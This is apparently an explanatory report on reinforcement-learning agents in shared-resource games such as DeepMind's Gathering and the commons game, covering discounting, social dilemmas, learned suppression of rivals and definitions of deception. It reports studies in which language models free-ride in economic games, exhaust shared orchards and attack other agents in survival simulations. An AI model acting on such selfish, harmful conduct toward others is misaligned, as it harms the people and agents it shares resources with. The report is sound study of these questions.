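# Hoarding, Suppression and Deception by Reinforcement Learning Agents in Resource Games

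## Reinforcement learning, shared resources and social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward, without being shown the right moves. Researchers often train several agents together in a small simulated world. In one popular kind of world, all the agents can gather from a limited supply of something, usually apples on a grid. An agent gets one point for each apple it gathers and no other reward. The question is whether agents trained this way will also learn to attack one another, hoard, and mislead.

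Agents learn to attack each other, at least where apples are scarce and the game gives them a way to attack. The evidence on hoarding and deception is more scattered, partly because it is harder to say what would count as either in a world this simple.

### How reward shapes behaviour

In the single-agent case, one agent moves around a grid. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a picture of the nearby squares, picks an action, such as stepping forward or turning left, and gets a reward of 1 if it stepped onto an apple and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from an observation. A policy can involve chance, for instance stepping forward nine times in ten and turning otherwise.

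Reward is what the agent receives now, while value is the total reward it can expect from this point on if it keeps to its policy. A bare square beside a full orchard gives no reward but has a high value, because apples are one step away. In most of these games an attack earns no reward, so an agent can only come to favour attacking through the attack's effect on later rewards.

Adding up later rewards requires a decision about how much they count. The usual choice is the discounted sum

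$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its value. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps about 0.003%, which is to say almost none. Another way to see the gap is to imagine an agent that gathers one apple every step forever. Its discounted total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so 100 apples at 0.99 and only 10 at 0.9. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the study from the AI company DeepMind that introduced an apple-collecting game called Gathering, used 0.99 by default, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

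The discount factor can decide whether an attack is worthwhile, even when the rules and rewards stay the same. Suppose two agents share a patch and each gathers an apple every second step. One could chase and hit the other for 5 steps, gathering nothing, and then have the patch to itself for 25 steps at one apple a step. Compared with peaceful gathering, the attack is worth about 8 extra apples at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.7 of an apple at 0.9, but at 0.8 it is worth less than peaceful gathering. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real games are messier.

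An agent usually can't do this sum in advance, because it starts without any description of how the game works. It has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, the method that Leibo and colleagues used, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much discounted reward will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. Each step of experience nudges the estimate:

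$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before.

This formula can raise the estimated value of an attack that earns no reward. Suppose the current estimate for firing a beam at a rival is 2, firing earns a reward of 0, and the situation that follows (a patch with no rival in it) has a best estimate of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate is $2 + 0.1 \times (0 + 9.9 - 2) = 2.79$. With repeated updates, the estimate climbs towards 9.9.

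An agent has to try firing before it can learn what firing is worth, so Q-learners act at random some of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, the share of random actions fell steadily from 100% at the start of training to 10%. Because a game screen can show too many different pictures to list in a table, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units estimated the values from the picture.

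### Several learners at once

The standard model for several agents acting together is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. In each state, all the agents choose an action at the same time, and each receives its own reward, which can depend on everybody's actions. The joint actions and chance then determine the next state. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, place the model between two simpler ones: the single-agent problem of the last few paragraphs, which has no other players, and the one-shot game of classical game theory, in which choices don't affect later situations. A Markov game has both other players and choices that affect later states.

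Agent $i$'s long-run payoff from a starting state $s_0$ looks much like the discounted sum above:

$$V_i(s_0, \vec{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ gets at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. Each agent's payoff depends on $\vec{\pi}$, the list of all agents' policies, so there is generally no single best policy. For example, peaceful gathering might be the best response to peaceful neighbours but a terrible response to aggressive ones. Theorists therefore replace the optimal policy with an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own.

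In most resource games the agents also see only part of the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) describes this extension, the partially observable Markov game, as one where each agent gets limited or noisy observations of the true state. In Gathering, an agent saw a coloured window 21 squares wide and 16 deep, mostly ahead of it. Two agents can therefore hold incompatible beliefs about the same world. This makes theorems harder to prove, but it also lets an agent mislead a rival, since a false trail is of little use if every agent can see the whole map.

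The simplest way to train several agents is to give each one its own copy of a single-agent algorithm. Each of these independent learners learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Yorulmaz and colleagues use a strict version, in which the agents cannot observe one another's policies, losses or value estimates and cannot communicate while they learn.

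The trouble is that this weather learns too. Say an agent has worked out that the northern patch is worth 8 apples, at a time when its rival was still wandering at random. Then the rival also learns to head north. The map is the same as before, but the estimate of 8 is now wrong. The agent moves south, which makes the north attractive to the rival again, and so on. In symbols, the chance that agent $i$ moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its own action $a_i$ is

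$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\right]$$

where $a_{-i}$ and $\pi_{-i}$ are the actions and policies of everybody else. If the others held their policies fixed, agent $i$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem. But those policies sit inside the expectation, and each time a rival learns something, agent $i$'s problem changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. Leibo and colleagues dealt with it in a practical way, by having each agent train on a stored batch of its recent experience and throw the oldest data away.

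In general, this process isn't guaranteed to settle on a sensible outcome. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of how learning agents might manipulate one another, notes that single-agent algorithms can work in multi-agent settings but that learning may also become highly unstable or fail altogether. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a sharper result about the coarse correlated equilibrium, a weak type of equilibrium in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to some other policy. Given a standard assumption about how hard a certain family of equilibrium problems is, no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent learners reach accurate equilibria of this kind in every discounted Markov game with mixed interests. They also give an algorithm that does it in somewhat more than polynomial time. The hardness result is about the worst case, and a two-player apple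 game may well be far from that. Still, if independent learners end up fighting, that alone doesn't show that fighting was an equilibrium of the game, let alone the only one.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that each agent's environment changes as the others learn, and they treated this as a property of real social life that a model should capture. They aimed to describe which social effects appear when every agent uses a particular learning rule. They also called independent learning a kind of bounded rationality because the agents do not reason about how the others learn, a limit that matters for deception.

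### When self-interest hurts everyone

The agents in these games have interests that partly conflict and partly align. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Social dilemmas therefore fall between zero-sum games, where two agents are opponents, and games where the agents share one reward and form a team.

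The classical version has two players, who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. There are four payoffs. Both players get $R$ (for reward) if both cooperate and $P$ (for punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when these conditions hold:

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
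2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. $T > R$, which is greed, or $P > S$, which is fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known case. With $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$ and $T = 4$, the first three conditions hold, since $3 > 1$, $3 > 0$ and $2 \times 3 > 4 + 0$. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

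The first comparison represents greed, since a player can do better by exploiting a cooperator than through mutual cooperation. The second represents fear, since a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both temptations, while two other standard games have only one each.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
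| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) define greed as the difference $T - R$ and fear as $P - S$, and explicitly set aside any emotional meaning. The terms can therefore describe software without implying that it has feelings.

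Many models combine greed and fear into one measure of how severe the dilemma is, such as $(R - P)/(T - S)$, which is 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma above. But a game with payoffs of 3, 1, 0.9 and 4.9 (in the order $R$, $P$, $S$, $T$) also scores 0.5, and it has a lot of greed and hardly any fear. Kitts and colleagues simulated players who copy their most successful neighbours on a network, varied greed and fear separately, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Greed and fear had quite different effects on how much cooperation survived, even though the simulated players responded to both in the same way. It is therefore useful to know which of them drives an attack, because an agent that attacks out of fear might stop if it could rely on its neighbour to stay peaceful, while one that attacks out of greed will attack a peaceful neighbour anyway.

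In a gathering game, cooperation and defection are patterns of behavior over hundreds of steps rather than single actions. They come in degrees, and each agent can partly see what the other is starting to do and react to it. Leibo and colleagues therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma. The researcher chooses one set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting, plays them against each other, and uses the long-run payoffs as $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the conditions above for at least one starting state.

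The first step requires some judgement. Aggressiveness is continuous, so researchers must choose a level below which a policy counts as cooperative and another above which it counts as defecting, and policies in between belong to neither set. The small payoff table also omits information. Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering and a second game, about hunting in a pack, both reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a change in conditions that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other.

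### Resource games and their dials

In this report, a resource game is a Markov game in which agents earn reward by gathering from a limited supply they share. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, name two properties that make a shared supply troublesome. Others are difficult to keep out, and whatever one agent takes leaves less for the rest. Fisheries and groundwater are examples.

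Some arithmetic shows why this leads to a dilemma. Suppose that picking one apple now reduces the orchard's later regrowth by three apples. An agent alone in the orchard gains 1 and loses 3, ignoring discounting, so it should hold back. If twelve agents share the orchard equally, the picker still gains 1 but loses only a quarter of an apple, and the other eleven bear the rest of the loss. Each of the twelve therefore has an incentive to pick. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, a single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, but groups of independent learners at first learned to harvest so fast that, at the worst point in training, no apples were left about halfway through an episode.

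Experimenters can adjust these games along several lines, and results from one setting don't automatically carry over to another.

The games differ most obviously in how apples regrow. In Gathering, each apple comes back a fixed number of frames after an agent takes it, so agents cannot destroy the supply, and the experimenter makes apples scarce by lengthening the wait. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have picked clean stays bare until the episode ends. Harvest works the same way, except that apples also cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing (*Gossip Agents*, 2026). In these two games, the agents, and not only the experimenter, can make apples scarce.

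With more gatherers, each bears a smaller share of the damage to the shared resource. Each must also adapt to more agents whose behavior changes as they learn.

Designers also choose how much the agents can see. Harvest gives each agent a fixed radius of view, but *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses a smaller variant with 2 agents, 16 apples and an 8-by-8 grid that both agents see in full. Such a variant is convenient for studying overharvesting but would be poorly suited to studying deception about where the apples are.

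The last design parameter is whether agents can remove one another, and for how long. In Gathering, two hits from a beam remove a player for a number of frames that the experimenter sets. In the commons game, one hit removes a player for 25 steps. Neither the shooter nor the target gains or loses any points directly, but the target cannot gather while it is out, and the shooter loses the time it spends chasing and aiming.

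This adjustable setting complicates the claim that aggression "emerges". In this literature, emergent behaviour is behaviour that learning produces although neither the reward nor the designer specified it. Agents can learn to fire a beam only because the designers put one in the game, but the designers did not specify whether, when or against whom an agent would fire. By this definition, the pattern of beam use is emergent.

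### Telling the four behaviours apart

People loosely call these agents "aggressive" and "selfish", and the experiments measure rather different things. An angler at a small lake can illustrate each of the four behaviours.

Suppression means acting to lower a rival's ability to gather, as when one angler cuts another's line. In a resource game, agents do this by firing the beam, so researchers can measure suppression fairly directly by counting shots.

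Exclusion means keeping others out of an area that holds the resource, as when an angler padlocks the gate to the only jetty. An agent can do this through suppression, by firing at anyone who crosses a border, or by blocking a doorway with its own body. Suppression does not always lead to exclusion, since an agent may hit rivals wherever it meets them. To show exclusion, a researcher has to look at where each agent gathers the resource.

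Hoarding means taking or holding more of a resource than one uses now, so that rivals cannot have it. The standard games Gathering and Harvest are poorly suited to studying it because agents consume apples and score points on contact, so they cannot store any. Fast picking in these games is overharvesting rather than hoarding. Hoarding in the strict sense requires a game in which agents can store things, or at least a case where an agent guards apples that it leaves on the tree.

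Deception means intentionally causing another agent to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The angler deceives a newcomer by saying that the north shore has no fish left, having caught six there that morning. Deception is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on what the agents do and also on what they believe and intend, both of which the formal definitions try to specify. If a movement happens to send a rival the wrong way and more apples follow, Q-learning can reinforce it even in an agent with no model of the rival's beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether this is deception or only resembles it. Chelărescu argues that games of mixed interests leave more room for deception than purely cooperative ones, and worries most about systems in which agents can reward one another, since an agent may train its neighbours to adopt policies that are bad for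 them.

The source of a behaviour also matters. An agent may learn to attack because attacking led to more apples. A designer may reward agents directly for attacking or misleading, in which case the behaviour is unsurprising. A researcher may calculate the best strategy for a game, which can show that deception would increase reward but not whether a learner would discover it. A language model may also play from written instructions, without any training on the game. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that groups of current frontier models exhausted a shared orchard in every trial. This is informative about those models, but they had already been trained extensively on other things, so their overharvesting doesn't show what they would have learned from being rewarded for apples.

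## Suppressing rivals when resources are scarce

Most of what researchers know about learned attacks in resource games goes back to Gathering, a two-player game about collecting apples from Leibo and colleagues. Tagging a rival earns no reward in itself, so an agent has a reason to do it only if it can collect more apples while the rival is gone.

### The Gathering experiment

At every step an agent picks one of eight actions: move in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam straight ahead, or stand still. An agent that fires therefore can't walk toward an apple in the same step. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

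Leibo and colleagues repeated the training while varying how long apples took to regrow, with slower regrowth making them scarcer, and how long a tagged agent was removed from the game. They call the removal time the "conflict-cost", which can mislead because the tagged agent bears it. A longer removal gives the agent that fired more time alone with the apples.

The measure of aggression was the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time that both agents were in play. Without the division, an agent that kept its rival off the map most of the time could look peaceful, because it would rarely have anyone to fire at.

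Agents trained with scarce apples or long removal times learned to fire often, while those trained with plentiful apples or short removal times fired less. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When firing rates did change later, they almost always rose. An agent that picks its actions at random fires on one step in eight, so all the agents started at the same rate, and the gap between settings comes from what they learned in each.

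The firing rate is a crude measure, though, because it includes shots that hit no one. In a poor orchard, an agent also has more steps with no apple to walk to, and it loses nothing by firing on those steps, so some of the extra firing could be harmless. But matches between the trained agents, described below, suggest that the firing did damage.

### When an attack pays

A second calculation with invented numbers shows why supply should matter as well as the discount factor. Suppose an agent can gather at most 0.2 apples a step because it has to walk between them. Tagging a rival takes 5 steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and then keeps the rival away for 25 steps.

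In a rich orchard, 0.5 apples grow back each step. Two agents can gather only 0.4 between them, so each already collects as fast as it can walk. An agent that removes its rival gains nothing and loses 5 steps, in which it could have gathered 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple.

In a poor orchard, 0.2 apples grow back each step and the two agents get 0.1 each. An attacker with the orchard to itself gets all 0.2, which adds up to 2.5 extra apples over 25 steps. It misses only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 apples during the five steps it spends chasing its rival away. Scarcity helps the attacker because it increases the gain from being alone and reduces the number of apples missed during the chase.

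With discounting, the net gain in the poor orchard is

$$0.1\left(\sum_{t=5}^{29}\gamma^t - \sum_{t=0}^{4}\gamma^t\right)$$

which is about 1.6 apples at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.14 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The discount factor also moves the point at which attacking starts to pay. At 0.99 an attack is worthwhile whenever the orchard grows fewer than about 0.32 apples a step, while at 0.9 the supply has to fall below about 0.23.

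Removal time has a similar effect. If a tag removed the rival for only 5 steps, the attacker in the poor orchard would gain 0.5 apples and lose 0.5, even before discounting. The calculation therefore matches the pattern in the experiment for both settings. The same reasoning should apply to the commons game of Perolat and colleagues.

The calculation makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the rival never dodges or fires back and that every shot hits. It also doesn't predict that aggression will keep rising as apples get scarcer. If the supply halves again, to 0.1 apples a step, an attack gains 1 extra apple instead of 2, before discounting. The attacker still collects two-thirds more than it would by harvesting peacefully, but a learner might find a difference of one apple harder to pick out from the noise.

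### Playing trained policies against each other

A high firing rate doesn't show that the agents face a social dilemma. To test that, Leibo and colleagues estimated $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ from matches between trained agents, and call the result an empirical payoff matrix. Their procedure went as follows:

1. Take the policies that agents learned with plentiful apples and short removal times as the cooperative set, and the policies they learned with scarce apples and long removal times as the defecting set.
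2. Choose a regrowth time and a removal time for the matches.
3. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each of the two players, and play all four pairings.
4. Enter the rewards in the matching cells, then draw again and repeat until the averages settle.
5. Do the same for every other combination of regrowth time and removal time.

The same two sets of policies can therefore produce different games in rich and poor orchards. The table illustrates this with the invented orchards above, giving the undiscounted harvest per 30 steps. It assumes that a hunted agent keeps gathering at its usual rate until the second hit, and that two aggressive agents take turns removing each other.

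| Outcome for one agent | Poor orchard (0.2 apples a step) | Rich orchard (0.5 apples a step) |
|---|---|---|
| R: both peaceful | 3 | 6 |
| T: attacks a peaceful rival | 5 | 5 |
| S: peaceful, but under attack | 0.5 | 1 |
| P: both attack | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

In the poor orchard, attacking is better whatever the rival does. In the rich orchard, attacking a peaceful rival wastes time, so greed is no longer a reason to attack. Fear can still be one, because an agent that expects an attack does better by shooting back (2.5 apples instead of 1).

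In the actual experiment, most settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, and some settings produced no dilemma. Leibo and colleagues' explanation of the two temptations is similar to the one in the table. Greed is the temptation to remove the rival and collect all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents usually alternate in tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires gets none.

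These matches also suggest that the shots take apples from the rival and are not idle, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma the aggressive policy earns more against a peaceful rival than a second peaceful policy would. If the aggressive policies did better only because training in poor orchards had taught them to find scarce apples, two of them together should also do well. In a social dilemma, however, two peaceful policies earn more than two aggressive ones.

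### Changing the agents instead of the orchard

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learners while keeping the game the same. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more readily, as the calculation above suggests. When apples were very plentiful, even the agents with the highest discount factors did not learn to attack, because apples came back faster than one agent could collect them.

A larger experience buffer, the store of recent steps from which each agent learns, had the opposite effect. Agents with room for a million steps were less aggressive than agents with room for 100,000. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps agents dodge the beam more than it helps them aim it. Another possibility is that agents with the larger buffer aim badly because they learn partly from how their rivals used to behave, since a million steps reach back 1,000 episodes. The experiment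 does not separate these explanations.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. The proposed explanation is that attacking is harder to learn than gathering. An agent can gather apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it has to work out where the rival is, line up with it, and hit it twice while it moves. A small network may have enough capacity to learn gathering but not much left for attacking.

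Their other game, Wolfpack, gives some support to this reading. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. Each reward is larger if both wolves are there, because in the game's story a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. Hunting together counts as cooperation and hunting alone as defection. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, so it is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone.

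The wolves hunted together more often when the group reward was higher or the capture radius larger. They learned to do this either by finding each other first and then going after the prey as a pair, or by having one wolf find the prey and wait nearby for the other. The payoff matrices for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

A larger network made the wolves more cooperative, the reverse of its effect in Gathering. A lone hunter needs to track only the prey, while a pack hunter also has to track its partner. In both games, agents with larger networks showed more of the behaviour that depends on the other player's position. A higher discount factor, which makes agents more patient, increased defection in both games, and a larger buffer reduced it.

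The explanation is good, but Leibo and colleagues judged the difficulty of each behaviour after seeing the results, based on what the behaviour involves. A direct test would change only the difficulty, for instance by widening the beam in Gathering to make aiming easy. If the explanation is right, small networks should then attack about as much as large ones.

### The claim that smarter AI is greedier

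The network result became the best-known part of the study. In the DeepMind blog post *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) reported that agents able to carry out more complex strategies tagged more often at every level of scarcity. According to Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, more intelligent networks turn aggressive sooner where aggression is beneficial. The article also mistook the 40 million training steps for 40 million rounds of the game. The technology site SiliconANGLE (2017) concluded more bluntly that a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive than cooperative.

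The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. It compared only two network sizes, which is too few to establish a trend, and the default network is tiny by the standards of modern AI, with about 34,000 adjustable weights if its layers are fully connected. The experiment recorded how often agents fired, which doesn't measure greed as a motive, and all the agents had the same motive, to collect apples. The same blog post reported the opposite result for Wolfpack. A fairer summary is that extra capacity helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder to carry out, which in Gathering was the attack.

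Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, objected that it is no surprise that an AI fires lasers in a game that allows it, and that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. But every agent in the study had the same beam and they fired at very different rates, so the presence of the beam can't explain the differences, while regrowth time and removal time can.

Evidence on the broader claim now comes mostly from language models, and it is mixed. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less in economic games than ordinary language models. This held for models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. In mixed groups, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 earned more than the non-reasoning GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies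 of o1 earned less overall.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes reasoning models that free-ride in public goods games, where everyone benefits from contributions that each player would prefer to leave to others. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in models that grew more cooperative than in models that drifted towards defection. The authors conclude that cooperation seems to depend less on general reasoning ability than on specific pro-social habits of thought.

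By contrast, in the most recent orchard results, from *OpenSocialJax*, the strongest of eight models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, kept its orchard productive for much longer than the others did because it worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow. The open-source models and the GPT models stripped their orchards early in every trial. But in a group with four other models, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in its notes that the apples it spared mostly went to others. That group exhausted its orchard about as fast as the weaker models did on their own.

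*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes the nearest language-model counterpart to the beam, a simulation in which agents can attack one another as resources run out. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when its instructions described the situation as a game. Several other models never attacked. Because this change in wording lowered the attack rate so much, the 83.3% is hard to interpret as a fixed trait of the model, let alone as a measure of its intelligence.

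### Has the scarcity effect held up?

Later researchers have mostly used Gathering for other purposes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, rebuilt it with a 40-frame regrowth time and a 20-frame removal time. They needed agents that cooperated to different degrees and noted that changing the supply of apples could produce them. They changed the rewards instead, adding a fraction of its partner's reward to each agent's own, because researchers can't always alter a game's engine. They therefore repeated the scarcity finding without testing it.

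*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a variant with the regrowth rule of the commons game. It drops a rule that let two agents tag each other at the same moment, because agents got stuck stunning each other and earned nothing. Small details of the rules can therefore produce a lot of firing that has nothing to do with scarcity.

A more recent remake does not use trial-and-error learning. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, put ten agents on a map with about 120 apple sites, where apples return after 25 steps and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. A language model wrote a policy as a computer program, all ten agents ran it, and the model revised the program based on the results. Given only the average reward, the model wrote combat routines, including one that chased wounded opponents within eight squares. Given measures of equality, sustainability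 and peace (the average number of agents in play) as well, it wrote a program that divided the map into territories and never fired.

The peaceful approach did not reduce the harvest. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the group gathered 4.59 apples a step with the extra feedback and 4.58 without it. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.53 and 3.47, a difference well within the spread between runs. But 120 sites that refill every 25 steps can yield only about 4.8 apples a step, so the Gemini programs were already close to the maximum. Because all ten agents ran the same code, and the model was told to raise the average reward, an attack could only move apples from one copy to another. This is closer to a team problem than to Leibo and colleagues' version of Gathering. Gallego also kept the regrowth time fixed, so the study did not test the effect of scarcity.

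The open benchmarks don't fill the gap either. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a large collection of multi-agent test games, includes a game about claiming territory in which one opponent is a very aggressive bot. The bot earned nothing extra for attacking, but it trained alongside agents that did, so its aggression comes partly from rewards the designers added. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine social dilemma games, but not Gathering. For its version of the commons game, it tracks how many apples remain, which measures overharvesting, not attacks. The main results of its 2026 successor, OpenSocialJax, also concern how fast the apples run out.

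Independent support comes instead from games that resemble Gathering. In a demonstration from *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training very large numbers of agents, agents competing for limited food learned to rush for the food first and then, when two of them came close, to try to kill each other. The demonstration did not include a world with plentiful food for comparison.

The closest thing to a second test is Survivor, a game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018). Agents get 5 points for eating food and a small penalty for killing another agent. With 225 agents on the map, they learned to gather food and left each other alone. With 630, those near the food rushed to it, while those further away started killing. The researchers made food scarce by adding agents instead of slowing regrowth. Scarcity led to more aggression, as it had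 in Gathering, even though killing carried a penalty.

However, agents in Survivor earn 1 point for attacking as a group, and a crowded map makes groups easier to form, so some of the extra violence may come from that bonus rather than from hunger. The pattern within the crowded map is stronger evidence that hunger matters, because the attackers were mainly agents that could not see any food. They had the least to lose by spending time on a fight, and the same logic applies in the poor orchard.

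The effect of removal time in Gathering has a loose parallel in simulated evolution. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, gave their agents no reward. The agents eat, reproduce with small random changes to their networks, and die, in populations that can exceed 60,000. In the standard version, one attack kills every agent in a three-by-three square. When the researchers made attacks weaker, the populations evolved to attack less and forage more, as agents in Gathering attack less when an attack removes a rival only briefly. But a dead agent in this world drops the food it was carrying, which the attacker can eat, so attacking is closer to predation than to clearing away a rival.

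The scarcity effect has one direct demonstration and some partial support, and none of these later studies repeats the original sweep. A repeat should no longer take much computing time. Guo and colleagues report that, on a single machine with one graphics processor, their software trains agents at least 50 times faster than the standard tools for Melting Pot. Someone would have to add Gathering to the software, count hits as well as shots, and run each setting many times.

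## Holding territory and hoarding

In Gathering, the experimenter sets how scarce the apples are. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, the agents make apples scarce themselves by eating them too fast, and only then do they start attacking one another. Some agents also learn to keep others out of part of the map. Agents trained only to gather can therefore learn to guard territory, but there is hardly any evidence that they learn to stockpile goods to keep them from others.

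### How the commons game works

Twelve agents share a large open map in episodes of 1,000 steps. They are the same kind of independent Q-learner as in Gathering, with the same small networks and a default discount factor of 0.99. The main difference is how apples grow. On every step, each empty apple site has a chance of growing a new apple that depends on how many apples are within 2 squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing changes |
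|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | forever |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

In an isolated patch of five apple sites arranged in a plus sign, each site is within two squares of all the others. If an agent eats all five apples, it gets 5 points and the patch stays bare until the episode ends. If it eats two, leaves three, and then takes each new apple as it grows, each of the two empty sites has a 0.05 chance of regrowing per step, so the patch produces 0.1 apples a step, or about 100 over the episode. If the agent eats one more apple at the start, leaving two, each of the three empty sites has only a 0.01 chance, and the patch produces about 30 apples, roughly 70 fewer.

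The real map is harder to manage because the patches lie close together. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), which uses a version of this game, notes that a sustainable policy has to pick from dense areas first and spare the apples that link one patch to the next. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses the same growth rates in a 12-agent game and also reports payoffs for a two-agent version, which turned out to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the two-agent version, agents that never fired and sometimes waited for apples to regrow each got about 0.3 points per step.

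### Four measures of how a group is doing

An agent's own score is a poor guide to how the group is doing in this game, because every agent can get better at picking apples while everyone's harvest shrinks. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the whole group.

Efficiency is the total number of apples that the group eats per step.

Sustainability is the average time step at which the agents eat their apples. A group that eats at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500. A group that eats at a steady rate for the first 500 steps and then runs out of apples scores about 250.

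Peace is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents the maximum is 12, and each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, so 120 hits in an episode would lower Peace to 9. Missed shots don't affect this measure, so it is a better guide to harm than the firing rate in Gathering.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N R_{\text{total}}}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

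Here $N$ is the number of agents, $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward over the episode, $R_{\text{total}}$ is all agents' combined reward, and the sum counts each pair of agents once. If two agents get 90 and 10, the only pair differs by 80 and $N R_{\text{total}} = 2 \times 100 = 200$, so $E = 1 - 80/200 = 0.6$. Equal rewards would give $E = 1$.

The lowest possible score is $E = 1/N$, when one agent takes everything. This is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.08 for twelve, so a score of 0.6 is close to the worst case for two agents but far from it for twelve.

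### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues found that training went through three phases, which they call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

The first phase lasts until about episode 900. The agents begin by wandering at random and eating whatever apples they run into. They gather inefficiently, so plenty of apples survive to seed new ones, and the total harvest is close to the highest the group ever reaches. The agents gradually learn to head for dense patches and not to fire, because firing doesn't benefit them.

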